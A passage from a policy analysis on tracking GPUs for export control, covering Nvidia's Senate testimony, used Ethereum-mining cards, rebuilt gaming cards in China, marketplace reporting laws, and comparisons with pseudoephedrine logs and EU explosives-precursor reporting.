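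This defence is serious because it fits both the market and the law. Nvidia often sells to a server builder and never deals with the company that uses the server, and the law doesn't make Nvidia responsible for every later owner. Nvidia has also at times acted to screen buyers. In 2024, for instance, it reportedly asked Super Micro and other sellers to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia.

Senators from both parties criticised Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, wanted to establish "who knew what and when they knew it", according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China, and of putting profit before national security. Senators also questioned his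 judgement about Megaspeed because he had not disclosed a relationship with one of its former executives. Huang testified in writing that he never gave the former executive confidential information.

Their strongest evidence concerns customers that Nvidia chose as partners and could have looked up, rather than anonymous renters at the end of a long chain. Huang said that Nvidia was investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates that it had learned about from recent press reports. One might expect a company with Nvidia's resources to have found them first. The day after the hearing, CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported that the Chinese government part-owned one of Nvidia's main partners in Southeast Asia, which also worked with four blacklisted Chinese organisations.

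However, Chinese ownership does not prove diversion, and selling to a Chinese-owned company in California is legal. Ownership also does not settle what Nvidia knew in the legal sense. Huang's statement is about what the company believed, while BIS's definition of knowledge also includes facts that a company consciously disregarded. His statement could be true and Nvidia could still have had knowledge under that definition if it had received specific warnings and kept selling.

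Nvidia's history weakens the claim that it cannot identify end users. If the investors' evidence in the mining case is right, its China team's list of ten large mining companies shows that Nvidia could identify big buyers beyond its direct customers when it had a commercial reason to. The claim is much more convincing for somebody who rents 50 GPUs for a week or an architecture practice that buys two servers from a local reseller.

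A Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that may show which warnings Nvidia received, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). House members had already questioned Huang behind closed doors for 11 hours. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

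## Second-hand cards after Ethereum mining ended, and gaming cards rebuilt for servers

Export files and repair contracts mostly cover new hardware, so used GPUs are harder to trace. On September 15, 2022, an update to the Ethereum network called the merge left the owners of millions of GPUs with no profitable use for them. Until then, the network had paid miners whose computers won a continuous guessing contest, so a faster GPU earned more money. The merge replaced the contest with a random draw among people who had put up some of the currency as collateral, which made hardware speed irrelevant.

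### How many cards were mining

Nobody had a list of the cards used to mine Ethereum, so estimates start from the network's hash rate, the total number of guesses its miners made per second. *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) explains that nobody could measure the hash rate directly either. The network adjusted the difficulty of the contest so that somebody won about every 13 seconds, and analysts inferred the number of guesses from the difficulty.

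As in Prysm's study of the earlier boom, dividing by the hash rate of one card then gives a number of cards. De Vries (2022), in *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability*, gives 871 trillion guesses a second for the day before the merge and 132 million for an Nvidia RTX 3090 Ti, one of the fastest cards:

871,000,000 million ÷ 132 million ≈ 6.6 million cards

Ethereum miners were making about 900 trillion guesses a second, which would take 9.5 million RTX 3080s. Most miners had slower cards, so the real number was probably much higher. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) estimated that it was closer to 20 million, in a mix of newer and older cards. That implies an average of 45 million guesses a second per card, halfway between AMD's old RX 580 (about 30 million) and Nvidia's RTX 3070 (about 60 million). Both were popular with miners.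 McDonald cites statistics from HiveOS, a program for managing mining machines, in which the RX 580 made up a third of the AMD GPUs in November 2021 and the RTX 3070 made up 17% of the Nvidia ones.

McDonald's own benchmarks give a slightly lower estimate. By 2022 typical hardware made about 0.48 million guesses a second per watt, and the median card drew 109 watts, so a typical card made about 52 million guesses a second. At that rate, the network would have needed about 17 million cards.

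Another method uses miners' spending to estimate how many cards they bought. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* reports the consultancy Bitpro's estimate that miners spent $15 billion from late 2020 to early 2022. Dividing that by the average price of a desktop card, about $1,056, gives about 14.2 million cards. This leaves out cards that miners already owned and assumes that they paid the same average price as everyone else. If they paid an average of $1,400, they bought only 10.7 million.

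All the hash-rate estimates share a weakness, because some miners used machines built only for mining. One such machine, the Jasminer X4, made 2.5 billion guesses a second, as many as 19 RTX 3090 Tis. De Vries suspects few miners bought it, since it came out less than a year before the merge and would be useless for anything else. If that's right, between 10 and 20 million graphics cards were mining Ethereum, about as many as manufacturers now ship in one or two quarters.

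The AI computing power of those cards is much harder to estimate. By the measure in the US export rules, an RTX 3080 has about an eighth of an H100's computing power, so 9.5 million of them would equal more than a million H100s. The real total was surely far lower, because Ethereum mining depended mainly on memory speed. An RX 580, for example, mined about a third as fast as an RTX 3080 but has only about a tenth of its computing power by the same measure.

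The Block's *What’s left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022) describes most of the network as small-scale and individual miners. McDonald looked at about 70,000 computers in one mining pool, a group of miners who share their income. About 31% of the computers had a single GPU, but they contributed only 3% of the pool's hash rate. About three-quarters of the hash rate came from faster machines, typically with six GPUs each. An individual could keep a six-GPU machine in a garage, but one company could also own thousands of them.

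Ethereum mining produced better evidence of where cards were than most sales records do. Some pools wrote their server's region into each block of transactions they completed, and miners usually connect to a nearby server. McDonald used these labels to assign 42% of all blocks to a region, then used what was known about each pool's members to assign another 48% to a mix of regions. This evidence stopped when Ethereum mining ended, and De Vries considers it impossible to track former mining hardware to its new uses.

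### Where the cards went

Some miners switched to other currencies. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023), in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, measured how much the hash rates of 20 such currencies rose. Each currency uses its own calculation, so the researchers converted the hash rates into Ethereum's using benchmarks for 12 popular GPUs, and chose the conversion that gave the lowest result. At the peak, the other currencies had absorbed at least 41% of Ethereum's hash rate. More than five months later, at least 12% remained with those currencies.

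Most miners had a good reason to stop. Tom's Hardware found that an RTX 3090 earned around $2.80 a day before the merge. In a quick test just afterwards, it earned $0.65 a day, less than the $0.96 that electricity for the whole computer cost. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* quotes an estimate by Ethan Vera, an executive at the mining company Luxor, that 20% to 30% of miners had already shut down. According to Kiffer and colleagues, some of those who carried on at a loss hoped the coins would rise in value, and others used the heat at home.

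Before the merge, Vera had predicted that other currencies could support about 100 trillion of Ethereum's guesses a second, or roughly 11%, which is close to the measured 12%. Hash rates measure only the cards that kept mining. The other 88% may have gone to gamers or AI companies, or into storage. One miner told The Block that if mining became unprofitable, the machines would stay switched off but would not be for sale.

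Many cards had changed hands before the merge. Harper, in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, knew of many miners who had sold up over the summer. Used prices of the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 had fallen by about 60% in the year to August 2022. They kept falling, as average eBay prices from Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge* and Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) show:

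| Card | August 2022 | September 1–14 | October | Change since August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $957 | $897 | $812 | −15% |
| RTX 3080 | $665 | $609 | $562 | −15% |
| RTX 3070 | $463 | $430 | $376 | −19% |
| GTX 1660 Super | $178 | $160 | $131 | −26% |
| RX 5700 XT | $276 | $218 | $177 | −36% |

Miners weren't the only cause. Nvidia and AMD were about to launch new cards, which normally pushes down the price of old ones.

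In October, eBay buyers bought about 18,500 cards of the models that Tom's Hardware tracked, not counting the new RTX 4090. That was about 600 a day, up from 380 a day in the first half of September. But even if every card had come from a miner, selling 6.6 million cards at that pace would have taken 30 years. Most of the cards that left mining must have gone elsewhere or stayed with their owners.

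Some of the cards were sold through Chinese marketplaces. A sell-off had already started there during the government's crackdown on mining in 2021. The Block's *Chinese crypto miners are dumping GPUs on secondhand trading site* reported that year that a growing number of posts on Xianyu, a marketplace for used goods, were offering stacks of GPUs. In June 2022, PC Gamer's *Miners are dumping GPUs via livestreamed auctions* described Chinese miners and South Asian internet cafés taking apart their mining machines and auctioning the cards on livestreams, where an RTX 3060 Ti sold for $300 to $350. The evidence for these auctions is a tweet and a post on Baidu, which is enough to show that they happened but not to estimate how many cards were sold.

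By contrast, most of the eBay listings that Rock Paper Shotgun looked at for the same card seemed to be one-off sales by private individuals. This is weak evidence that few miners were selling there, because a miner who sold thirty cards one at a time from several accounts would look the same.

A few large miners kept their GPUs and looked for AI customers. Sharp's 2023 company newsletter, *HIVE’s Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture*, describes how the Canadian mining company HIVE was moving its 38,000 Nvidia GPUs from mining to cloud computing. This was easier for HIVE than for most miners because its fleet, as Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge* reports, included workstation cards such as the A4000 and a data-centre card, the A40. Even so, Bitcoin News reported in late 2023 that only 2,600 of HIVE's GPUs, about 7% of the original fleet,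 were working on computing platforms.

CoreWeave, now a big AI cloud company, got 61% of its 2022 revenue from Ethereum mining, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025). It had started renting out GPUs for AI before Ethereum mining ended that year. Its revenue grew from $15.8 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, and by then most of its 250,000 GPUs were Nvidia's newer Hopper data-centre models. The company therefore moved from mining to AI mainly by buying different GPUs.

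HIVE kept its cards, so its purchase records would have remained a good guide to who owned them and where they were, and would have been wrong only about their use. When a gamer bought an RTX 3080 from a miner's garage, the original sales record also became wrong about the card's owner and address.

### What a used sale leaves behind

When a miner sells a card on a marketplace such as eBay and ships it to the buyer, the marketplace has records of the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the date, the listing's text and photos, and a delivery address. These can be better than the records of the original sale. If the miner bought the card for cash in a shop, the marketplace may be the first company to connect it with a named owner.

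The listing is much less precise than an invoice, though. A seller may write "RTX 3080, works great" without the board partner's name or part number, or offer "10 mixed GPUs from mining rig" as one lot. A serial number may be legible in one of the photos, but the marketplace normally has no field for it. Without that number, nobody can match the used sale to the board partner's file on the same card. (A transferable warranty helps if the new owner registers the card.)

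Tax and consumer-protection laws make marketplaces identify some of their sellers. Four of them would matter in another sell-off:

| Law | Applies since | Sellers it covers | What the marketplace collects or reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1099-K, US federal tax reporting | 2011 | More than 200 transactions and more than $20,000 in a year | Name, address, tax number, number of payments and monthly totals |
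| DAC7, EU tax reporting | January 2023 | At least 30 sales, or more than €2,000, in a year | Name, address, tax number, number of sales and quarterly totals |
| INFORM Consumers Act, US | June 2023 | At least 200 sales of new or unused products, and at least $5,000 in revenue, in 12 months | Bank account, tax number and contact details, which the marketplace must verify |
| Digital Services Act, EU | February 2024 | Businesses selling to consumers, with no minimum | Name, address, proof of identity, payment account and any trade-register number |

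Only the American tax form existed when miners were selling their cards in autumn 2022. Congress had voted to lower the form's reporting threshold to $600 a year, but the IRS postponed the change, and Congress restored the old threshold in 2025.

Suppose a miner in Ohio sells 150 used RTX 3080s on eBay, one at a time, at October's average price of $562. The miner receives $84,300, but the federal tax rule doesn't require a form because there were fewer than 200 transactions. (Some states have lower thresholds.) The INFORM Consumers Act doesn't require an identity check either, because the sales are too few and the law covers only new or unused products. A miner could therefore sell 2,000 used cards without the check that a scalper would have to pass for selling 200 sealed ones.

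If the miner lived in Germany and sold the cards there today, the marketplace would have to report the sales under DAC7. Even five RTX 3080s at around €500 each would exceed the €2,000 limit. For 150 sales, the tax office would learn the miner's name, the number of sales and the total paid, but not that the goods were graphics cards.

The Digital Services Act might also apply, depending on whether the miner counts as a business. The marketplace would then have to collect the identity details before letting the miner sell, and make a reasonable effort to check them. Small marketplaces are exempt. The marketplace must delete the details six months after the trader leaves, so if a miner sells everything and closes the account, the details could be gone within the year.

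None of these laws requires a marketplace to identify or report the buyer. They exist to collect tax and to stop people from selling stolen, fake or dangerous goods, and the seller matters more for those purposes. A list of sellers mostly shows where the GPUs used to be. To find out where they went, an analyst would have to get the buyers' addresses from the marketplace's order records.

Someone who buys many used cards is easier to find than someone who buys one. A marketplace could use the order data it already needs for refunds and delivery to search for accounts that had bought fifty or more recent GPUs in a year. The search would miss buyers who spread their purchases over several marketplaces, as well as some cards with vague listings.

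Private sales leave far fewer records. A buyer who answers a local advertisement and pays cash in person may give no name, and the website that ran the advertisement may have no record of whether the sale happened. A miner can also sell all their cards at once to a dealer, who then has a purchase record for tax purposes. Mark D'Aria, the head of Bitpro, which buys and sells used GPUs, told The Block that he expected a flood of offers on the day of the merge. A few dozen such dealers might together know more about former mining cards than any marketplace, but each would know only about the cards it handled.

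### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

Workshops in China have turned gaming cards into different products by moving their GPU chips and memory onto boards that fit in servers, where large gaming cards often don't. The practice attracted attention in late 2023, after the United States extended its export controls to the GeForce RTX 4090.

The best-known figure comes from a factory manager who told the *Financial Times* that he had been responsible for taking apart more than 4,000 GeForce cards in December, up from about 1,000 in November. Tom's Hardware relayed the interview in *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. Managers said the main customers were public enterprises and small AI labs that had not stocked up on AI chips before the October controls.

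If all 4,000 cards were RTX 4090s and the chips survived, one month's work would have supplied as much computing power as about 1,300 H100s by the export rules' measure. At that rate, the factory would have passed BIS's new threshold for "significant" computing power, about 2,270 RTX 4090s, in a little over two weeks. A map of dispersed computing power should also include owners like small AI labs.

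By 2025 some of these cards were apparently for sale again. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* passes on a report by the Taiwanese newspaper *DigiTimes* that Chinese data centres with too few customers were refurbishing RTX 4090 Ds with 48 gigabytes of memory and selling them as new. Prices ranged from 20,000 to 40,000 yuan (about $2,735 to $5,470). According to the report, a data centre needed at least 70% of its capacity in use to make a profit, but less than 20% was active. Renting out the cards would take three to five years to recover their cost, which made selling them attractive. Tom's Hardware wasn't sure whether the cards had been used before the sale.

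Workshops later began converting a newer model, the RTX 5090. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video from the Chinese site Bilibili that shows a largely automated production line and shelves full of cards.

It seems well established that the trade exists. The *Financial Times* spoke to managers at more than one factory, and photos on Chinese social media showed piles of cards waiting to be rebuilt. Nvidia sold the RTX 4090 D with only 24 gigabytes of memory, so somebody must have modified the 48-gigabyte version.

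The evidence about scale is much weaker. The figure of 4,000 cards comes from one man's account of one month at one factory, during a rush after new export controls. Multiplying that figure by twelve months or by the number of known factories would give a large but nearly meaningless total. The figure is also for cards his factory took apart, some of which may not have become working server cards. The *DigiTimes* report gives prices and percentages but no number of cards.

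TechRadar bases its claim of "thousands" on the one video, which it found through the website Guru3D, and gives no count. A video can show that a production line ran on the day of filming, but not how many days a year it runs. TechRadar assumes the cards are full-speed RTX 5090s, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. It writes that the permitted version, the RTX 5090 D, had not been released, but Nvidia had launched it in China in January 2025. The video is poor evidence of smuggling because the two versions use the same kind of chip and a viewer could easily mistake one for the other.

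### A gaming card on paper

Suppose Gigabyte makes an RTX 4090 and sells it to a distributor, which sells it to a shop. All three companies accurately record it as a gaming card, and Gigabyte records the serial number on its label. The shop sells the card to a trader, who sells it to a workshop. The workshop moves the chip to a new board, leaving the label on the old one, and sells the new board to an AI lab.

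Gigabyte's file still lists a gaming card that went to a distributor. The lab's invoice, if it has one, lists a server card from a company Gigabyte may never have heard of. Any serial number on the new board has no connection to Gigabyte's. When a data centre later sells the card as new, the new invoice leaves out both the original gaming card and the data centre's own use of the rebuilt card.

The total number of GPUs in the sales records is still right, because the workshop makes no new chips and, if the work goes well, destroys none. An analyst who knew only how many RTX 4090s Nvidia had sold could still put an upper limit on the computing power they provide. But dividing that total by use or location would introduce errors. A cluster of 500 rebuilt cards at an AI lab would appear in the records as 500 gaming cards, perhaps in several countries, and an analyst who had excluded gaming products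 would miss it.

The workshop's purchases would be easier to notice. Four thousand cards a month is more than 130 a day, far more than any gamer or ordinary computer shop needs. But the photos described by Tom's Hardware show cards from at least six brands: Gainward, Palit, Asus, Colorful, Zotac and Gigabyte. If the workshop bought equally from all six, each brand would have supplied fewer than 700 cards a month, probably through several traders. No board partner would have seen the whole order, but a distributor or large trader that handled several brands might have.

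The GPU's UUID, which software can read, might also link the two histories, but only if it stays with the chip on the new board and the board partner recorded it with the serial number. The lab that owns the card would also have to run the software and share the result, and a lab that had evaded the export controls would have little reason to do so.

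## Cold-medicine purchase logs in the United States

American pharmacies must record who buys most packs of pseudoephedrine, whereas a shop can sell a graphics card for cash without learning the buyer's name. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in cold and allergy medicines such as Sudafed. Most people buy it for a blocked nose, but small illegal laboratories also use it to make methamphetamine. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect during 2006, requires the records and limits how much each person can buy.

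Congress had tried narrower rules first. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) describe a series of federal laws that first regulated bulk powder, in 1988, and later some tablets, but exempted blister packs. After each law, methamphetamine producers switched to products that were still unregulated. Nvidia responded similarly to the export limit for GPUs by launching the RTX 4090 D, which falls just below it.

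### From a paper log to a blocked sale

*Drug Control* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Act works in a shop. The medicine stays behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. The buyer shows photo identification, enters a name, address, date and time in a logbook, and signs it. The seller checks the name and adds the product and quantity. The shop must keep each entry for at least two years. A single pack with no more than 60 milligrams, about one adult dose, needs no entry.

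A shop may sell one person at most 3.6 grams a day. A buyer who knowingly purchases more than 9 grams in 30 days breaks the law, according to *CMEA General Information*, a summary by the Drug Enforcement Administration. With paper logs, a pharmacist could enforce the daily limit in one shop but couldn't see what a customer had bought elsewhere. Police who wanted to add up someone's purchases had to go from shop to shop and copy the entries.

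The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx) put these entries in a shared database. The seller enters the buyer's details before completing the sale, and the system adds up that person's purchases across all participating shops and states. The system immediately notifies the shop if the sale would exceed the limit, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Washington State Methamphetamine Precursor Electronic Tracking System*. The seller then refuses the sale, though most such systems allow an override if, for example, the customer is threatening staff.

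In 2011, NPLEx recorded 15.5 million purchases in 11 states and blocked another 435,406, or 2.7% of all attempts. Some blocks occurred because the customer was too young or had a drug conviction, not because of the quantity limit. The system handled 18.7 million purchases in the first seven months of 2012, more than the number of graphics cards manufacturers now ship worldwide in a quarter. A shared log of graphics-card sales would therefore not need an unusually large database.

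The medicine's manufacturers pay for NPLEx. They had an incentive to do so because some states were considering requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine, which would have greatly reduced their sales. GPU companies might also pay for a shared log if they expected stricter rules without one.

Police can search NPLEx and set up an email alert for when a particular person buys pseudoephedrine. A Tennessee task force used such an alert to find a buyer who was supplying a methamphetamine producer in Mississippi. But officers in Tennessee and Indiana told GAO that their older systems, which recorded excessive purchases without blocking them, had been more useful for finding suspects. Buying over the limit was an offence, and police could use the record of it to get a search warrant. NPLEx blocks most people from exceeding the limit, so their purchases look legal.

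### Fewer laboratories, but no clear fall in drug use

Police reported 24,155 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2004, including dump sites and seizures of equipment. The number fell to 6,951 in 2007 and then rose to 15,314 in 2010. Because the decline began before most states had restricted sales, the national totals can't measure the restrictions' effect.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states introduced their own restrictions at different times. Dobkin and colleagues compared monthly changes in states that already had a law with changes in states that didn't yet have one, allowing for each state's existing trend. The laws reduced the number of laboratories that police found in an average state by about five a month from 13.9, a 36% drop. Production capacity fell by an estimated 26%, less than the number of laboratories, because the laws mainly affected smaller ones.

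They found no sign that methamphetamine became scarcer for users. The estimated changes in price ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89 a gram, compared with an average price of $49, and none was statistically significant. Workplace drug tests, hospital tests and arrests showed no clear change either. The workplace estimate was precise enough to make a change of more than 10% in the rate of positive tests unlikely, though that data ended in April 2006.

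The study can't show how much of the fall in the number of laboratories came from keeping records. Dobkin and colleagues dated each law from its first restriction, which could be a purchase limit, an identity check, a storage rule or a logbook. Only 24 of the states required a logbook.

GAO compared electronic tracking with the stricter approach of Oregon and Mississippi, which required a prescription. The table also includes Washington, Oregon's neighbour, which had neither policy until it joined NPLEx in October 2011.

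| State | Main control | Incidents in 2005 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Electronic tracking from 2008 | 616 | 310 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | Electronic tracking from 2006 | 329 | 114 | 880 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | Electronic tracking from 2006 | 1,751 | 603 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
| Oregon | Prescription from 2006 | 232 | 43 | 21 | 11 |
| Washington | Neither until October 2011 | 547 | 240 | 46 | 33 |

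The evidence that prescription rules worked and tracking didn't is mixed. GAO's statistical model associated Oregon's prescription rule with a fall of more than 90% in its laboratory rate, after adjusting for other factors. But incidents in Washington fell by 94% between 2005 and 2011, almost exactly as much as in Oregon. A second statistical method supported the direction of GAO's result but couldn't establish its size. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviews 26 studies, including one that found that Oregon's prescription rule had no effect and that Mississippi's led to a fall of about 50%.

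The evidence against tracking is also weaker than it looks. Tennessee didn't join NPLEx until January 2012, and its older system didn't block sales, so the state's rise in meth lab incidents is little evidence of whether blocking works. The Tennessee Comptroller (2014), the state's auditor, later compared several states and found no conclusive link between particular controls and the number of incidents.

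Requiring a prescription had a clearer effect on sales. Recorded sales of pseudoephedrine in Mississippi fell by about three-quarters, from 749,000 packs in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Some of the lost sales would have gone to illegal laboratories, and some customers went to neighbouring states, where people with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 purchases. An industry-backed study, described in Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013), had predicted that a national prescription rule would reduce use by 83%. Mississippi repealed its rule in 2021, according to *NPLEx (National Precursor Log Exchange)*, a page by the manufacturers' trade association, CHPA. Oregon has also dropped its rule.

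Meanwhile, production moved abroad. One study in Giommoni and colleagues' review estimated that the controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. Imports' share of the market then rose from about 60% to 75–85% near the Mexican border, and from 40% to 60–75% in the areas farthest away. These imports prevented most of the price increase that the controls would otherwise have caused. According to the DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment*, Mexican groups now dominate the market, and more than 98% of the samples the agency tested were made with a method that doesn't need pseudoephedrine.

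Controls higher up the supply chain have sometimes had a bigger effect, at least for a while. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that a 1995 government action against suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients tripled the drug's price and halved related hospital admissions. The price stayed high for only four months, and most of the other effects had faded within 18. Giommoni and colleagues judged 5 of 10 wholesale controls effective, compared with 7 of 25 retail controls. They explain that large producers didn't get their ingredients from local pharmacies. The comparison is rough because the controls differed in many other ways.

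That explanation is relevant to GPUs because a log at the shop counter would miss buyers like the Chinese mining companies that ordered up to 100,000 cards at a time from Nvidia's partners.

### Recruited buyers

The main way around a personal limit is to use more people. Methamphetamine producers recruited students, elderly people, homeless people and others to buy the legal amount at several shops and hand it over, a practice known as smurfing. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100. (The money-laundering version, splitting a payment to avoid a reporting threshold, is called structuring.)

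GAO attributes the rise in laboratories after 2007 mainly to smurfing and to a new production method that needed less pseudoephedrine. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker also blame Mexican import restrictions in 2008 and 2009, which made American production more attractive again.

False identification makes smurfing harder to detect. In 2012, police in Tennessee found a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine in nine months. The tracking system had blocked only one of their purchases. Eight people could have bought 648 grams in that time under their own names without exceeding the 30-day limit. The false identities therefore may have added little to the amount the group could buy, but they kept the same eight names from appearing at the limit every month.

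Recruiting buyers would add proportionally much less to the cost of a graphics card than to the cost of cold medicine. A producer who paid $30 for a $7 box paid more than four times the shop price, whereas a $100 fee for buying a $2,000 card would add 5%. The organiser would have to trust each buyer with an expensive card, but scalpers already do this when shops allow only one per customer.

### A purchase limit for graphics cards

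People use up medicine, and one person can take only so much. An adult taking the maximum dose of 240 milligrams a day needs 7.2 grams in 30 days, so the federal limit of 9 grams should be enough for anyone buying only for themselves. Mississippi's current monthly limit is 7.2 grams.

Even this limit can catch people who buy for others. Surf Wiki describes the 2006 arrest of a man with allergies who had stocked up because his son, who also had them, was going to a church camp.

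Graphics cards have no equivalent of a maximum dose. Most gamers need one, but a 3D artist may use four in one workstation, and a small AI company may have a good use for as many as it can afford. Limiting the number of cards would also be a poor way to limit computing power, because an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has more than twice the computing power of an RTX 5080 by the export rules' measure.

A card also lasts for years, so a limit on purchases slows down the growth of a collection without setting a maximum size. If someone may buy *L* cards in each period and a card lasts for *T* periods, that person can eventually own

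*L* × *T* cards

If each buyer can purchase two cards every 90 days and a card stays useful for five years, one buyer could accumulate about 40 cards, and ten people working together could have 400. To limit how many cards people own, the sales log would have to become a register of who owns every card. It would have to subtract each card that an owner sold, gave away or threw out, and add those that changed hands to the new owner's total.

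Pseudoephedrine is also easier to control because it is sold at regulated counters. Shops that sell it must certify to the DEA that they follow the rules, so the agency knows which shops should be keeping logs. Graphics cards are sold by many kinds of seller, with no equivalent regulated counter. A rule that covered only boxed cards would miss the same GPUs sold inside gaming PCs, and one that covered only new products would miss second-hand sales.

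In less than a year, people with Oregon identification made more than 30,000 purchases of cold medicine in neighbouring states. Some of them probably just wanted to avoid a doctor's appointment, but anyone collecting graphics cards could also avoid local controls by buying in another state or ordering from abroad.

Showing identification once every few years would be a small nuisance for a gamer in a shop and hardly noticeable in an online order. The bigger drawback would be a permanent record of millions of harmless purchases. Some people might also choose a worse product to avoid the check. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*, a study of Western Australia, raises the possibility that customers there turned to a less effective decongestant. A gamer might similarly settle for a slower card just below the limit.

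### Small studios and laboratories

A limit would restrict businesses much more. Suppose an animation studio with 12 artists needs 24 cards, and each buyer may have two every 90 days. If the studio counts as one buyer, it will get its last pair more than two and a half years after the first. It could instead ask each artist to buy two cards and reimburse them, and all 24 could arrive that week. But the log would then list 12 households with two cards each, just as it would if someone had recruited 12 strangers to buy the cards.

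If the limit counted GPUs, a university laboratory couldn't buy even one eight-GPU server. Counting products instead would let it buy two of these servers every 90 days. With H100s, the two servers would have as much computing power as about 70 RTX 5080s by the export rules' measure, while a gamer still couldn't buy a third card in that time.

Businesses and universities could be exempted or given higher limits, but sellers would then need the ownership and end-use checks that exporters already struggle with. If a company registration were enough, a front company like Janford Realtor would qualify. Prescriptions do something similar for medicine, because a doctor confirms that the patient needs it, and neither Oregon nor Mississippi set a maximum amount. Police in those two states knew of no case in which a methamphetamine producer had obtained pseudoephedrine through a forged or improper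 prescription. However, no profession can confirm how many GPUs an animation studio needs.

A log without a limit would be easier on the studio and probably more informative. The studio could order all 24 cards through its company account, and the seller would record them under the right name and address. This wouldn't stop anyone from buying many cards, and a buyer who wanted to hide their purchases could still recruit helpers. But honest businesses would no longer have a reason to spread their purchases among their employees.

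## Reports of suspicious purchases of explosives ingredients

American pharmacies log nearly every pack of pseudoephedrine, but European shops can sell many ingredients of home-made explosives without recording who bought them. Instead, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, requires their staff to notice and report buyers who behave oddly. It covers chemicals known as explosives precursors, many of which have ordinary uses in homes, in workshops and on farms.

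A similar system for graphics cards would not keep a permanent log of gamers' purchases, but it would depend heavily on cashiers' judgement of which sales are suspicious.

### Who has to show what

The strictest rules apply to "restricted" chemicals, certain precursors above a set concentration. Members of the public may not buy, import, own or use them unless their country licenses them to. A licence lasts at most three years. Before granting one, the authorities consider why applicants need the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how they will store it and whether they have a criminal record. According to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), at least eight EU countries have some form of licensing, while 16 others and Norway have a ban.

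Businesses can buy restricted chemicals for their own work. The seller asks for the company representative's proof of identity, the company's name, address and registration number, its trade, and the intended use. The seller then has to judge whether that use fits the trade.

| Buyer and product | What the seller checks | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Private buyer with a licence, restricted chemical | Identity and licence | The details for 18 months, and the amount written on the licence |
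| Business, restricted chemical | Representative's identity, company details and intended use | The details for 18 months |
| Anyone, other listed chemicals | Whether the purchase looks suspicious | The ordinary sales record, plus any report |

Sellers write the amount of each purchase on a private buyer's licence, so the next seller can see what the buyer bought elsewhere without a shared database like the one American pharmacies use. A buyer could presumably hide that history by claiming to have lost the licence, unless the authority that issues the replacement asks questions.

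The business check would suit GPU resellers better than the licence. It needs no purchase limit, and a seller who has checked a customer within the past year only has to repeat the questions if a new order differs significantly from earlier ones. An architecture practice that buys two workstations every few months would fill in one form a year, but if it ordered 200 GPUs, the reseller would have to ask again.

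The check also applies to sales within one country, so a similar rule would have made Janford Realtor's dealer record what the AI chips were for. A dishonest dealer could still invent a plausible answer.

Sellers would need to keep records of GPU sales for longer than 18 months, though. The European Union explains in the Regulation's preamble that sellers keep buyers' details because someone may make a bomb long after buying the ingredients. A graphics card may stay useful for five years, so if the seller could delete the buyer's details after 18 months, more than two-thirds of the card's useful life could still remain by then.

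### Reports within a day

Sellers must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious. They may refuse the sale but must report the attempt either way, with the customer's identity if they know it. They must also report significant thefts and losses within 24 hours of discovering them. Each country has at least one contact point that takes reports day and night. Germany has 16, one for each state, so a buyer who visits shops in Hamburg and Bremen could prompt reports to two offices.

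The duty to report failed attempts to buy would be useful for GPUs. When Tommy Shad English's alleged order for a business in Thailand fell through, a European-style rule would have required the seller to report it to the authorities, probably before English allegedly tried again.

Online marketplaces have lighter duties than shops. They don't have to check buyers' identities or licences, but they must tell their sellers about the rules, help them comply, and look for suspicious transactions. bol's *Explosives Precursors Act*, a notice from a Dutch marketplace to the companies that sell on it, explains that bol has to report suspicious transactions, losses and thefts. The EU did not want marketplaces to have to monitor everything. A marketplace that misses a suspicious sale isn't liable under the Regulation if its detection procedures were reasonable.

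A marketplace may be better able than a cashier to notice a pattern, because it can add up one account's purchases from many sellers. For GPUs, it could find an account that had bought three cards from each of twenty sellers, even if no single order looked strange.

### The warning signs in a GPU shop

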